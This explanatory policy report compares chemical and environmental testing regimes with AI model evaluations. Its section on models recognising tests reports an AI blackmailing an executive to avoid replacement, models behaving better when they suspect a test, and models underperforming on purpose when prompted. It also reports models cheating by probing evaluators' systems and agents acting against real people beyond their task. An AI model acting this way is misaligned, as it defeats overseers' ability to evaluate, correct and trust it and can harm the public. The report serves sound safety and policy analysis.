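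A federal appeals court eased the condition in 1988 by ruling that the EPA needed only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a risk. The alternative worked much like a tonnage threshold, because under a 1993 policy the agency generally treated a million pounds a year, about 450 tonnes, as substantial production. But every set of tests needed its own regulation, which could take years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979.

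Congress rewrote these powers in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without issuing a regulation when it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It normally has to start with screening tests or existing information and use the results to decide whether more tests are needed. However, it can go straight to an advanced test if existing information justifies that, for example because the chemical closely resembles a known poison.

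According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the EPA had issued no test order under TSCA since October 2024 and was unlikely to order tests on its newest priority chemicals until it received existing studies, now due in 2027. Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, said it was unclear when the orders would resume.

For AI models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the European Commission is in a similar position to the EPA before 2016. It has to justify designating a model before the provider is required to evaluate it, and the best justification would be the results of an evaluation.

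### Exclusion, assessment and full statement

American environmental review leaves the decision to move up mostly to an official's judgement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), federal agencies study the effects of their own actions, which include giving permits or money to private projects. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, describe three levels:

| Level | When the agency uses it | Time |
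|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know | Legal limit of one year |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect | Legal limit of two years, or three for very complex cases |

An agency can start at any level. If it expects a new dam to have significant effects, it can go straight to the full statement. If it is unsure, it makes an assessment, then either writes the full statement or issues a *finding of no significant impact*, which ends the review. Opponents can challenge that finding in court.

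Very few actions reach the last stage, a full statement. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office cited a White House estimate that about 95% of reviews were exclusions, less than 5% were assessments and less than 1% were full statements. Zapatka and Landau found a similar pattern among about 32,000 reviews of energy projects, of which 91% were exclusions. The share of exclusions was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management. Their data are incomplete for several other agencies.

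A high share of exclusions could mean that most federal actions are harmless or that officials exclude actions that need closer study. The data on solar projects are somewhat reassuring, because projects with more generating capacity were more likely to get a closer study. Zapatka and Landau caution that the share doesn't show whether agencies put the right actions into the excluded categories. A few large projects can also matter more than thousands of small ones.

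Many projects avoid a full environmental impact statement by reducing their expected harm. If an assessment shows that drilling would disturb grizzly bears, the mining company can agree not to drill in the seasons when bears use the area. The agency can then issue what lawyers call a mitigated finding of no significant impact. In *Cabinet Mountains* (1982), a federal appeals court accepted this approach for exploratory drilling in a Montana wilderness because the protective measures were meant to compensate fully for the harm.

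NEPA doesn't oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option, so a company that changes its plans to avoid a long study may do more to protect the bears than one that completes the study and then drills as planned. But the finding rests on a prediction that the measures will work. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that agencies relied heavily on such findings but rarely checked what happened afterward. In 2011 the White House's environmental council advised agencies to monitor the measures they had relied on.

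Something similar happens in AI when a developer adds filters that block questions about weapons and then judges the remaining risk acceptable. The filters may well make the model safer, but somebody has to attack them to find out, and a thief who stole the model's weights could run it without them.

An agency can also study a whole programme once and then write shorter reviews of the projects within it, which is known as tiering. Only 161 of 1,326 assessments and full statements on low-carbon energy in Zapatka and Landau's data were tiered. The typical tiered statement took less time than an ordinary one, but this comparison leaves out the time spent on the programme study. Similarly, an AI developer could save effort by evaluating a base model thoroughly and testing each later version only for what has changed.

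### From benchmarks to human trials

AI developers also start with cheap tests. An automated benchmark gives a model hundreds or thousands of questions or tasks, and software marks the answers, often within hours. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security engineers spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model. A human trial, or *uplift study*, compares people who have access to the model with people who don't, and can take months.

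The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out when a company should move from light tests to fuller ones. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories run light evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose in advance, which might be a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development, a period of time or wider access for users. Worrying results should lead to a broader or deeper assessment. Even if the light tests find nothing, the company must make a full assessment before it first puts the model on the market. The code lists red-teaming and uplift studies among the possible methods but doesn't require a human trial for every model.

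OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a clearer sequence of stages. Its automated tests are proxies for dangerous capabilities, and each has a score at which the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI can then follow up with a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts, evaluations by outside groups or studies in a biology laboratory. A group of safety staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

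Anthropic's policy of October 2024 committed the company to a full assessment when a model's effective compute reached four times that of the last model it had fully assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The six-month rule is a sensible addition because it covers gains made after training, which a count of training operations largely misses.

More recently, Anthropic has used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

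In all these systems the company chooses most of the triggers, runs or commissions most of the tests and interprets the results. A signatory of the EU code must send the AI Office a report on its model but doesn't need approval to launch it. Under REACH, by contrast, the company can't choose its tonnage bands, and ECHA decides which of the expensive tests it must run.

The highest stage of AI testing is also the slowest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices, in which one group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, and the difference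 was not statistically significant.

This result is a useful correction to high scores on biology benchmarks, because answering a written question is different from keeping cells alive in a dish. But it doesn't show that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its result may not apply to the stronger models that developers had released by the time it was published.

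Requiring a human trial before each launch would delay a model by months, but if the regulator let the launch go ahead, most users might have moved on to the next model by the time the result arrived. How a model is treated while the result is pending therefore matters as much as the test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof. In the endocrine program, pesticides with unsettled results stayed on sale. Anthropic's approach is safer, but it was voluntary, and a competitor might choose differently.

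### When a model recognises the test

A solvent affects a rat the same way whether or not anyone is running an experiment, but AI models increasingly show signs of recognising tests. Many write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can count how often a model mentions that the situation may be artificial.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they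 had expected.

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has noticed the same trend. According to the company, newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. For example, an unrealistic reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test.

The closest precedent is the Volkswagen emissions case. In 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure.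 Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to distinguish tests from real use without anybody intending it.

There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an email assistant in a fictional company, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it had written that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that the suspicion caused the better behaviour, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Later in 2025 Anthropic tested this more directly by suppressing the internal signals linked to such suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased moderately in some cases.

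The 96% figure also needs to be compared with the rate in real conversations, which is harder to get. If a model mentioned a possible test just as often in real conversations, its suspicion would not help it recognise tests, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour in use. The risk comes from a model that can tell the two apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The model's result was well above chance, and models have improved a great deal since.

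Models can also interfere with tests by cheating. AISI has caught models doing this on its evaluations, and treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring may miss some attempts. In one case, a setup error had made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Such cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it tends to produce false positives rather than false negatives.

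Deliberate underperformance would be worse for a regulator. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on research into more than 30 leading systems, found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when testers prompted them to, but had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. That finding dates from late 2025, and a model good at hiding its abilities would leave little evidence.

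### What a pass is worth

How much a test result reveals depends on what the test measures. If a model breaks into a secure computer during a test, it has the ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may not have tried, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. A good result in a test of behaviour is even weaker evidence of safety, because a model that recognises the test only has to behave well for a short time, which doesn't require hiding any skill.

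The invented example used earlier, in which 2% of models are dangerous, shows the size of the loss. If a test detects 80% of the dangerous models and never flags a harmless one, about 0.4% of the models that pass are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, it detects only 40%, and the dangerous share among models that pass rises to about 1.2%. If all of them do so, the share stays at 2%, and passing the test provides no evidence that a model is safe.

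Running more tests doesn't necessarily help. With a second, independent test that also detects 80% of dangerous models, the dangerous share among models that pass both would fall below 0.1%. But if dangerous models pass the first test because they recognise tests, they will probably pass the second too, and the share would stay near 0.4%. A regulator gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real work. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use as well as running fixed tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

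Making tests more realistic also helps, but it can make them dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access for a hacking evaluation, to give them the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents went well beyond their task and took action against real people. After reporting the incident in August 2026, the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute could resume most of its work by October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. Those limits protect the public, but blocking most of the internet also gives an agent one more clue that it is in a test.

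One way round this would be to make a limited release the last stage of testing. A company could give the model to a few hundred supervised customers and compare its behaviour with that in the earlier tests, much as researchers compared Volkswagen's cars on the road and in the laboratory. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the earlier results. This method is better at finding common faults than rare catastrophes, because a few hundred customers may never ask the model for the kind of help that regulators fear most.

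## What the tests cost and how regulators lighten the load

Firms typically paid between €60,000 and €90,000 to register a substance under REACH, going by a 2015 survey that consultants carried out for the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) gives the averages per firm and substance:

| Yearly volume | Small and medium-sized firms | Large firms |
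|---|---|---|
| 10–100 tonnes | €73,250 | €69,839 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €63,723 | €88,603 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €86,733 | €80,619 |

The survey gives no average for the lowest band. One small British company put the cost of a 1–10 tonne dossier at £12,000 before fees, according to the *Summary of responses and government response* (2025) from Defra, the UK's environment department.

The cost hardly rises with tonnage, even though each band adds tests. This is probably because high-volume substances had more old studies to draw on and more firms to share the cost. The figures for 10–100 tonnes are also unreliable, because the survey took place three years before most firms in that band had to register.

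Fees to ECHA made up only 14% of the cost in the 100–1,000 tonne band. Most of the money went on obtaining the data and preparing the dossier.

Before REACH became law, the industry association Cefic predicted that it would cost €20–30 billion, and consultants working for German industry warned that, at worst, Germany could lose 2.35 million jobs. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) puts the final cost of registration at about €3 billion, or 0.048% of the industry's sales over the period. Cefic's forecast covered the whole law, not just registration, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But the other costs that the Commission could estimate, such as €170 million a year for new restrictions on dangerous substances, are far too small to explain the difference.

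The Commission's own forecast, by contrast, was too low. It expected the first two registration deadlines to cost €1.7 billion, but they cost between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion.

### The most expensive tests

Between 2009 and 2016, ECHA required 1,907 of the most important tests in its decisions on dossiers. The European Commission estimates that these cost about €200 million in total, which is roughly €105,000 each.

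Reproduction studies cost far more than that. In the traditional version, a laboratory doses rats, breeds them, and follows two generations of offspring. The study takes about 2,600 animals and nine months, according to *Guidance for Triggering or Waiving an Extended One-generation Reproduction Toxicity Study*. PharmTech's *REACH program may carry six times expected cost* reported a forecast by the toxicologist Thomas Hartung that REACH would require 14,000 such studies, and that all REACH tests together would use 54 million animals and cost €9.5 billion. About 70% of the money would go on reproductive testing. That would be €475,000 per study if it all paid for the 14,000 studies, so the forecast implies a somewhat lower price.

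The forecast was much too high for the first decade, since ECHA's 1,907 demands covered every kind of important test. Regulators also found a cheaper design, the extended one-generation study, which normally stops after the first generation of offspring and so saves many animals. ECHA's *Report of a study on the cost and practicalities* explains that this design can replace the older study under certain conditions.

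### The cost of one more tonne

Suppose a firm earns a profit of €1,000 on each tonne and must pay for about three average tests, at €300,000 in total, once it passes 100 tonnes a year.

| Yearly sales | Test cost per kilogram, first year | Test cost per kilogram, spread over ten years | Time to earn back the cost from all sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 tonnes | €2.97 | €0.30 | 3 years |
| 900 tonnes | €0.33 | €0.03 | 4 months |

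A firm that already sells 99 tonnes and could sell 101 is in an even worse position. The extra two tonnes would bring in €2,000 a year, so the tests would take 150 years to pay for themselves. A firm that expects to grow from 99 tonnes to 900 would recover the cost in under five months. Firms between these two cases have a reason to stop at 99 tonnes or go well past 100, as the English solar developers did at 50 megawatts.

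Sharing test data reduces the jump in cost at 100 tonnes. If two other firms need the same data, each of the three pays €100,000. The threshold is therefore hardest on a firm that is the only registrant of a substance and sells just over 100 tonnes of it.

### Small firms, lost substances and new products

Small firms have fewer products over which to spread the cost. In the 2015 survey, 36% of small and medium-sized firms said substances had disappeared from the market because of the 2013 deadline, compared with 25% of large firms. Among firms that had withdrawn substances themselves, 47% of the smaller ones blamed registration costs, compared with 35% of the large ones.

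It is less clear whether small firms pay more for each registration. The European Commission reports that their costs were 5–25% higher for the 2013 deadline. But that deadline covered the 100–1,000 tonne band, where the Commission's table shows small firms paying less. The Commission says the figures vary too much to draw a definite conclusion.

A withdrawal isn't always a loss to the public. If a firm drops a toxic solvent that it can't afford to test, customers may switch to something safer, or to something equally bad that another firm has registered. The survey counted withdrawals without recording which of these happened.

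The evidence on innovation is mixed too. Some companies moved research staff onto compliance work, while others learned from the data, and 23% of respondents said this had helped them launch a new product or service. REACH also lets firms that use a substance for research and development notify ECHA instead of registering it, and about a fifth of these notifications have led to a registration.

The main difficulty for public health is that the costs come before the benefits. The European Commission estimates that REACH could bring health benefits worth €50 billion over 30 years and environmental benefits of about the same size, but these projections are carried over from earlier work. When researchers interviewed people in the industry, most expected long-term benefits, but none could give an example. The evidence is better for the new restrictions, which the Commission estimates bring benefits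 of €380 million a year, more than twice their cost. Registration contributes to these benefits because officials need to know about a substance's dangers before they can restrict it.

Another study for the Commission estimated that the light requirements for 1–10 tonnes return about €10 for every €1 spent, and that tougher requirements would bring roughly proportional benefits. Even if that is right, the registrant pays for the tests, while the benefits go to people who would otherwise have fallen ill. An industry survey and a public-health study can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same test and both be correct.

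### Sharing the bill

By 2018 firms had made 90,637 registrations for 21,601 substances, or about four per substance, so the duty to share data avoided much repeated testing.

If four firms split a €100,000 study, each pays €25,000. When a fifth joins, its fair share is €20,000, and the other four should each get €5,000 back. In practice, the firm that owns the study can ask for more, because the newcomer can't sell its product without the data. Firms also argue about who should pay for tests required only in the highest band, and for the lawyers and consultants who run the group.

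These payments are usually some thousands of euros per substance, according to *Registration fees* from Cyprus's Ministry of Labour. An EU regulation in force since January 2016 spells out what "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" sharing means, and ECHA can step in as a last resort if firms can't agree.

Free-riding is the opposite problem. If latecomers paid nothing, every firm would wait for another to commission the study. REACH makes latecomers pay for data less than 12 years old but lets them use older data for registration free of charge. A firm can therefore still save money by entering the market late enough.

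AI developers can share far fewer test results than chemical companies can. Two importers of the same solvent need only one rat study between them, but a result for one company's AI model is weak evidence about a rival's. Developers can still share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers systemic risk, encourages them to do so.

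### Borrowing results from a similar substance

Under read-across, a firm uses test data on one substance to fill a gap for a similar one. If a 90-day rat study exists for a closely related substance, the firm may argue that its own substance would give the same result, which could save about 100 animals and three months of dosing.

Similar structure alone doesn't justify using one substance's test results for another. Pentane and hexane are both simple chains of carbon and hydrogen, and hexane is just one carbon atom longer. But the body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves, and it doesn't do this with pentane. A firm that used pentane's results for hexane would miss the danger. A good argument for sharing results therefore explains how the body absorbs and breaks down both substances, and usually includes some test data on each to show that they behave alike.

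The firm also chooses which similar chemical to compare its own with, and it has an incentive to choose a harmless one. Firms used read-across more than the Commission had expected, and ECHA has rejected many of their arguments as too weak. The firm then has to pay for the test anyway, years later.

### Waivers and computer predictions

A firm can also ask to skip a test that would be pointless or impossible. For example, it may not need a long-term fish study if it can show that the substance never reaches water. The waiver depends on an accurate description of how people use the substance. If the firm later starts selling it for use in car washes, someone has to notice that the reason for the waiver no longer applies.

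According to the European Commission, one main reason registration cost more than forecast is that firms used computer predictions much less than expected. Predictions were supposed to bring the largest savings, and in 2003 the Commission assumed that regulators would soon accept them in place of many tests. But predictions work best for simple properties, while the expensive studies look for effects on whole animals, such as reduced fertility, that can arise in dozens of ways.

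The Commission originally expected registrations in the 10–100 tonne band to cost €581 million. Consultants later put the cost at up to €1,136 million, nearly twice as much, partly because they made pessimistic assumptions about how soon regulators would accept predictions and read-across, which had not been validated.

### Phased deadlines

REACH gave firms until 2010 to register existing substances above 1,000 tonnes, until 2013 for those above 100 tonnes, and until 2018 for the rest. Some especially dangerous substances, including those known to cause cancer, had to meet the first deadline even at low volumes. The staggered deadlines spread out the work for laboratories and firms and let everyone learn from the first round.

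A later deadline leaves the public less protected, because people go on using a substance before anyone has supplied the data. It also makes further delays easier to request. Firms that have not yet spent any money can argue that the rules are still uncertain, while those that prepared early don't recover what they spent. Britain has postponed its deadlines several times.

### UK REACH: paying twice for the same data

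When Great Britain left the EU's chemicals system at the end of 2020, about 20,000 substances on its market already had EU registrations, but the British regulator didn't receive the data behind them. Britain had copied REACH into its own law, so firms would have to register the substances again.

Defra's *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024) estimates that this would cost about £2 billion by 2030. Most of the money would buy access to studies that European firms already owned, so it would produce little new knowledge about the substances. Government fees were much smaller. The UK government's *Regulatory fees for British chemicals sector slashed* (2025) announced a new standard registration fee of £2,222 and estimated that all the fee cuts together would save firms £40 million over six years.

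Defra decided that British officials didn't need a complete copy of the European data. Under the model in Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), firms will submit *hazard conclusions*, such as whether a substance irritates the skin and what level of exposure is safe, rather than the full studies. The regulator can demand more data if it needs them. According to Intertek's *New alternative transitional registration model* (2026), the government expects the cost to fall by about 70%, to around £600 million.

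Nearly 90% of large and medium-sized businesses that answered Defra's 2024 consultation agreed that dropping the detailed hazard data wouldn't compromise protection. Five of the nine campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations disagreed. Some feared that more hazardous substances would enter the British market than the European one. Most of the answers came from firms that would save money from the change, so counting them doesn't settle whether protection would suffer.

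A better reason for concern is that Defra removed part of what was meant to make up for the missing data. In 2024 it proposed that firms supply less information on hazards but more on how people in Britain use and come into contact with each substance. It had found that the EU dossiers were often incomplete on use and exposure. Businesses objected to the cost, and the final version drops this extra requirement while still reducing the hazard information. The regulator can still demand data later, but a firm that receives such a demand may have to buy access to the European study after all.

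The deadlines kept moving while this went on:

| Decision | Deadlines for registration |
|---|---|
| 2019 | October 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2023, 2025 and 2027 |
| 2023 | October 2026, 2028 and 2030 |
| 2025 | October 2029, 2030 and 2031 |

The UK government (2023) wanted to spare firms from buying European data they might not need. In the next consultation, 70% of respondents gave their first preference to deadlines two years apart, ending in 2033. Environmental groups preferred a final deadline in April 2031. The government chose yearly deadlines, partly because the new model requires much less work, and they are now law, according to HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)*. The last firms will therefore register ten years after the original deadline.

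Industry isn't satisfied either. In Manufacturing Chemist's *UK REACH ATRm*, the Chemical Business Association says the remaining cost probably runs into hundreds of millions of pounds and questions whether the deadlines are achievable. Some firms also told Defra that they kept their imports of certain substances below one tonne a year, because importing a tonne or more would require a full registration.

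Dropping the duplicate data was reasonable for substances the EU had already examined, but it would be much harder to justify for a new substance, because nobody else has the studies.

### What AI evaluations cost

No official body appears to have published an estimate of the money or compute needed for a full set of capability evaluations under the AI Act. The best official figure is the European Commission's statement that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, including time to design the test, fix faults and analyse the results.

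The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For a rough estimate of staff costs, suppose a team of five spends 20 days evaluating each risk, at $1,000 per person per day. That comes to 400 person-days, or $400,000. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run at 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so the evaluations would add nearly 6%. At 10^26 operations they would add about 0.6%. As with tonnage, the fixed cost is proportionally highest just above the threshold.

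Computing is usually a small part of the cost of testing. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model with 200 billion parameters that attempts 1,000 tasks ten times each, using a million tokens per attempt, therefore needs about 4 × 10^21 operations. That is 0.04% of the operations in a training run at the EU's threshold.

These sums leave out the most expensive items: independent evaluators' fees, laboratory trials that need dozens of volunteers and months of supervision, and launch delays, which may cost a leading company more than all its tests. Four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks, but qualified people are scarce, and a smaller company may have to run the evaluations one after another. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to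 follow it.

### Three questions about a test

EU law requires regulators to keep burdens proportionate to their purpose. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, a group that included staff of the EU's AI Office, applied this principle to AI in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, published in *Science* in February 2026. They set out a test with three steps. The three steps are to establish whether the evaluation provides meaningful information about the risk, whether a less burdensome evaluation would provide the same information, and whether the information is worth the burden.

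The burden of testing includes compute, development work, and disruption to a company's infrastructure or launch plans, according to Irregular's summary, *Science Policy Forum Paper*. Irregular is an AI security company, and its chief executive co-wrote the paper being summarized.

A laboratory trial that measures whether a model helps novices with work related to biological weapons is clearly relevant to the risk, but how much it reveals depends on its size. The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether AI helped the novices. A trial with four times as many people would be much more useful, but also much more expensive. If its central estimate were the same, the plausible range would run from almost no effect to nearly doubling the novices' chance of success.

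A written biology test is far cheaper than a trial, but it can't show whether somebody could carry out the work by hand. It may still be enough in clear cases. If the model fails basic questions, no trial is needed to establish that it would teach people poorly. A recent trial of a very similar model might also make a new one unnecessary.

Whether a trial is worth the burden depends on what the developer would do with the result, so the same trial can be proportionate for one company and disproportionate for another with an identical model. If a company is going to apply its strictest safeguards anyway, the trial can't change that decision and isn't worth months of delay. If a company wants to remove those safeguards because it thinks the model is harmless, a mistake could kill many people, and a trial is easy to justify.

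A practical weakness of this approach is that the company knows the costs and the regulator mostly doesn't. Cefic's forecast of €20–30 billion gives regulators good reason to ask companies for invoices. Judging each test separately could also lead a regulator to approve ten evaluations that are each worthwhile but largely repeat one another.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Code of Practice has its own version of read-across. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a *safe reference model* for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. The company must still assess that risk itself, but it doesn't need to get an independent external evaluation of it or publish a summary of its safety report.

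The new model has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The model's scores on short benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The company also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error.

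| | Read-across for chemicals | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm compares | Structure, behaviour in the body, existing tests | Risk scenarios, benchmark scores, known differences |
| What it can conclude | The likely result of a missing test, good or bad | Only that the new model is no more dangerous |
| What it saves | The missing test | External evaluation and some publication |
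| Whose data it can use | Another firm's, usually for payment | Its own, or another developer's if it has full access |

The Code is stricter than read-across in some ways. The comparison replaces only part of the work, and the company must run benchmarks on the new model rather than rely only on its similarity to an earlier model. Developers could benefit a good deal when they make a smaller, cheaper version of an approved model, but rightly not when their new model is more capable than any before it.

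The choice of reference model is a weak point. A model that has been through the full process qualifies if the company found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify, even if it was never fully assessed, as long as the company knows enough about it and there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The EU used to treat chemicals on sale before 1981 in a similar way, taking familiarity as a sign of safety.

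Small differences could also add up. Suppose model B scores one point higher than model A, model C one point higher than B, and so on, with each difference too small to matter. If each model becomes the reference for the next, the tenth could score nine points above model A, the only one that outsiders examined. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with one that had an external evaluation.

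If a model recognised a benchmark and underperformed on it, the exemption would also remove the outside evaluators most likely to notice. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The Code doesn't automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

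## How regulators check that the tests were done

Under REACH, the firm that wants to sell a chemical chooses the laboratory, pays for the tests and writes the summary that ECHA reads. In environmental screening, the builder's consultants describe the site, and an AI company likewise evaluates its own model. The results can be wrong even if nobody lies. A firm may rely on an old study with too few rats, or find a convenient reason to skip a test, and nobody inside the firm gains much by objecting.

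A regulator can check a dossier in two ways. In a *completeness check*, it makes sure that every required item is there. In a *compliance check*, scientists read the items and judge whether they meet the legal requirements. Suppose a dossier needs a 90-day rat study, and the firm instead submits a study of another substance with a paragraph arguing that the two substances are similar. The dossier passes the completeness check, but only a toxicologist who reads the paragraph can tell whether the argument is sound.

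ECHA puts every dossier through a completeness check, largely by computer. If the dossier passes and the firm pays the fee, the firm gets a registration number and can start selling. At this stage the data only have to look valid and credible, according to ChemSec's *The ultimate guide to cheat regulation and sell toxic chemicals* (2020), and ECHA can't refuse a number over poor data. Compliance checks often come years later, and most dossiers have never had one.

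### What the German agencies found

Two German federal agencies, the Umweltbundesamt and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), have done the most thorough outside check. BfR says their project examined more than 3,800 dossiers for substances registered at 100 tonnes a year or more.

They began with 1,932 dossiers in the band above 1,000 tonnes, all submitted for the 2010 deadline. Staff spent five months checking seven *endpoints*, the properties on which the law requires data, such as effects on reproduction. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) explains that they labelled an endpoint "compliant" if it met the standard requirements, "non-compliant" if it didn't, and "complex" if a quick check couldn't settle the matter. At least one endpoint was complex in 42% of the dossiers, according to *REACH Compliance*, a report from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV). In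 these cases, the firm had usually borrowed data from another substance or given a reason for leaving out the test.

The agencies therefore went back to the borrowed data and waivers, which Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017), in *REACH Compliance*, evaluated for the same band. They also extended the project to the band below. Food Packaging Forum reports the results that the agencies presented in 2018:

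| Result | Over 1,000 tonnes | 100–1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 31% | 44% |
| Non-compliant | 32% | 19% |
| Complex | 37% | 37% |

The larger band did worse, perhaps because its firms registered first and had more tests to supply.

A more detailed check settled some of the complex cases. Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) puts the non-compliant share in the 100–1,000 tonne band at an average of 24% across eight endpoints, ranging from 9% to 46%. The share was lowest for reproductive toxicity and highest for ecotoxicity, according to CIRS, a chemicals consultancy. The 24% is a minimum, because many entries were still complex after the check.

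CIRS also warns that these percentages apply to endpoints, not to whole dossiers, which can fail on several endpoints. If each of eight endpoints had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the others, 89% of dossiers would have at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the dossiers of careless firms, so the true share should be lower, but it could still be very high.

### ECHA's own compliance checks

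By the end of 2013, ECHA had finished checking more than 1,000 dossiers from the first deadline and found 69% of them non-compliant on at least one point, as its director of evaluation said in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. In 2018 it completed 286 evaluations and asked for more information in 211 of them, or 74%, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. But ECHA mostly picks dossiers it has some reason to doubt, so these rates are weak evidence about the average dossier.

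REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum to 20%, to be met by the end of 2023 for registrations of 100 tonnes or more and by the end of 2027 for smaller ones. ECHA had already planned to check about 30% of all registered substances by 2027.

By the end of 2024, ECHA had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, including 34% of those at 100 tonnes or more, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*. Joint registration helped a lot, because one check of the shared data covers every firm that relies on them. In 2024, 313 checks covered almost 2,000 registrations.

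Some firms leave the joint registration and submit their own dossier. ECHA examined 13 of these dossiers in 2025 and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. A firm that leaves may save its share of the cost of the data, so these dossiers are an obvious place to look for gaps, though 13 is a small sample.

According to ECHA's latest five-year report, as summarised in EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*, dossiers have improved over the past five years, but many substances still await a full evaluation. Britain has far fewer dossiers and has checked a larger share of them. Its regulator completed checks on 51 dossiers for new substances between 2021 and 2025, 44% of those in scope, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

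### What happens after a failed check

The firm and the member states comment on the draft decision, and some firms move to a lower tonnage band at this stage. ECHA's final decision then sets a testing deadline, which can be years away if the firm has to run a long animal study. The firm has three months to appeal, and an appeal suspends the decision until the Board of Appeal rules.

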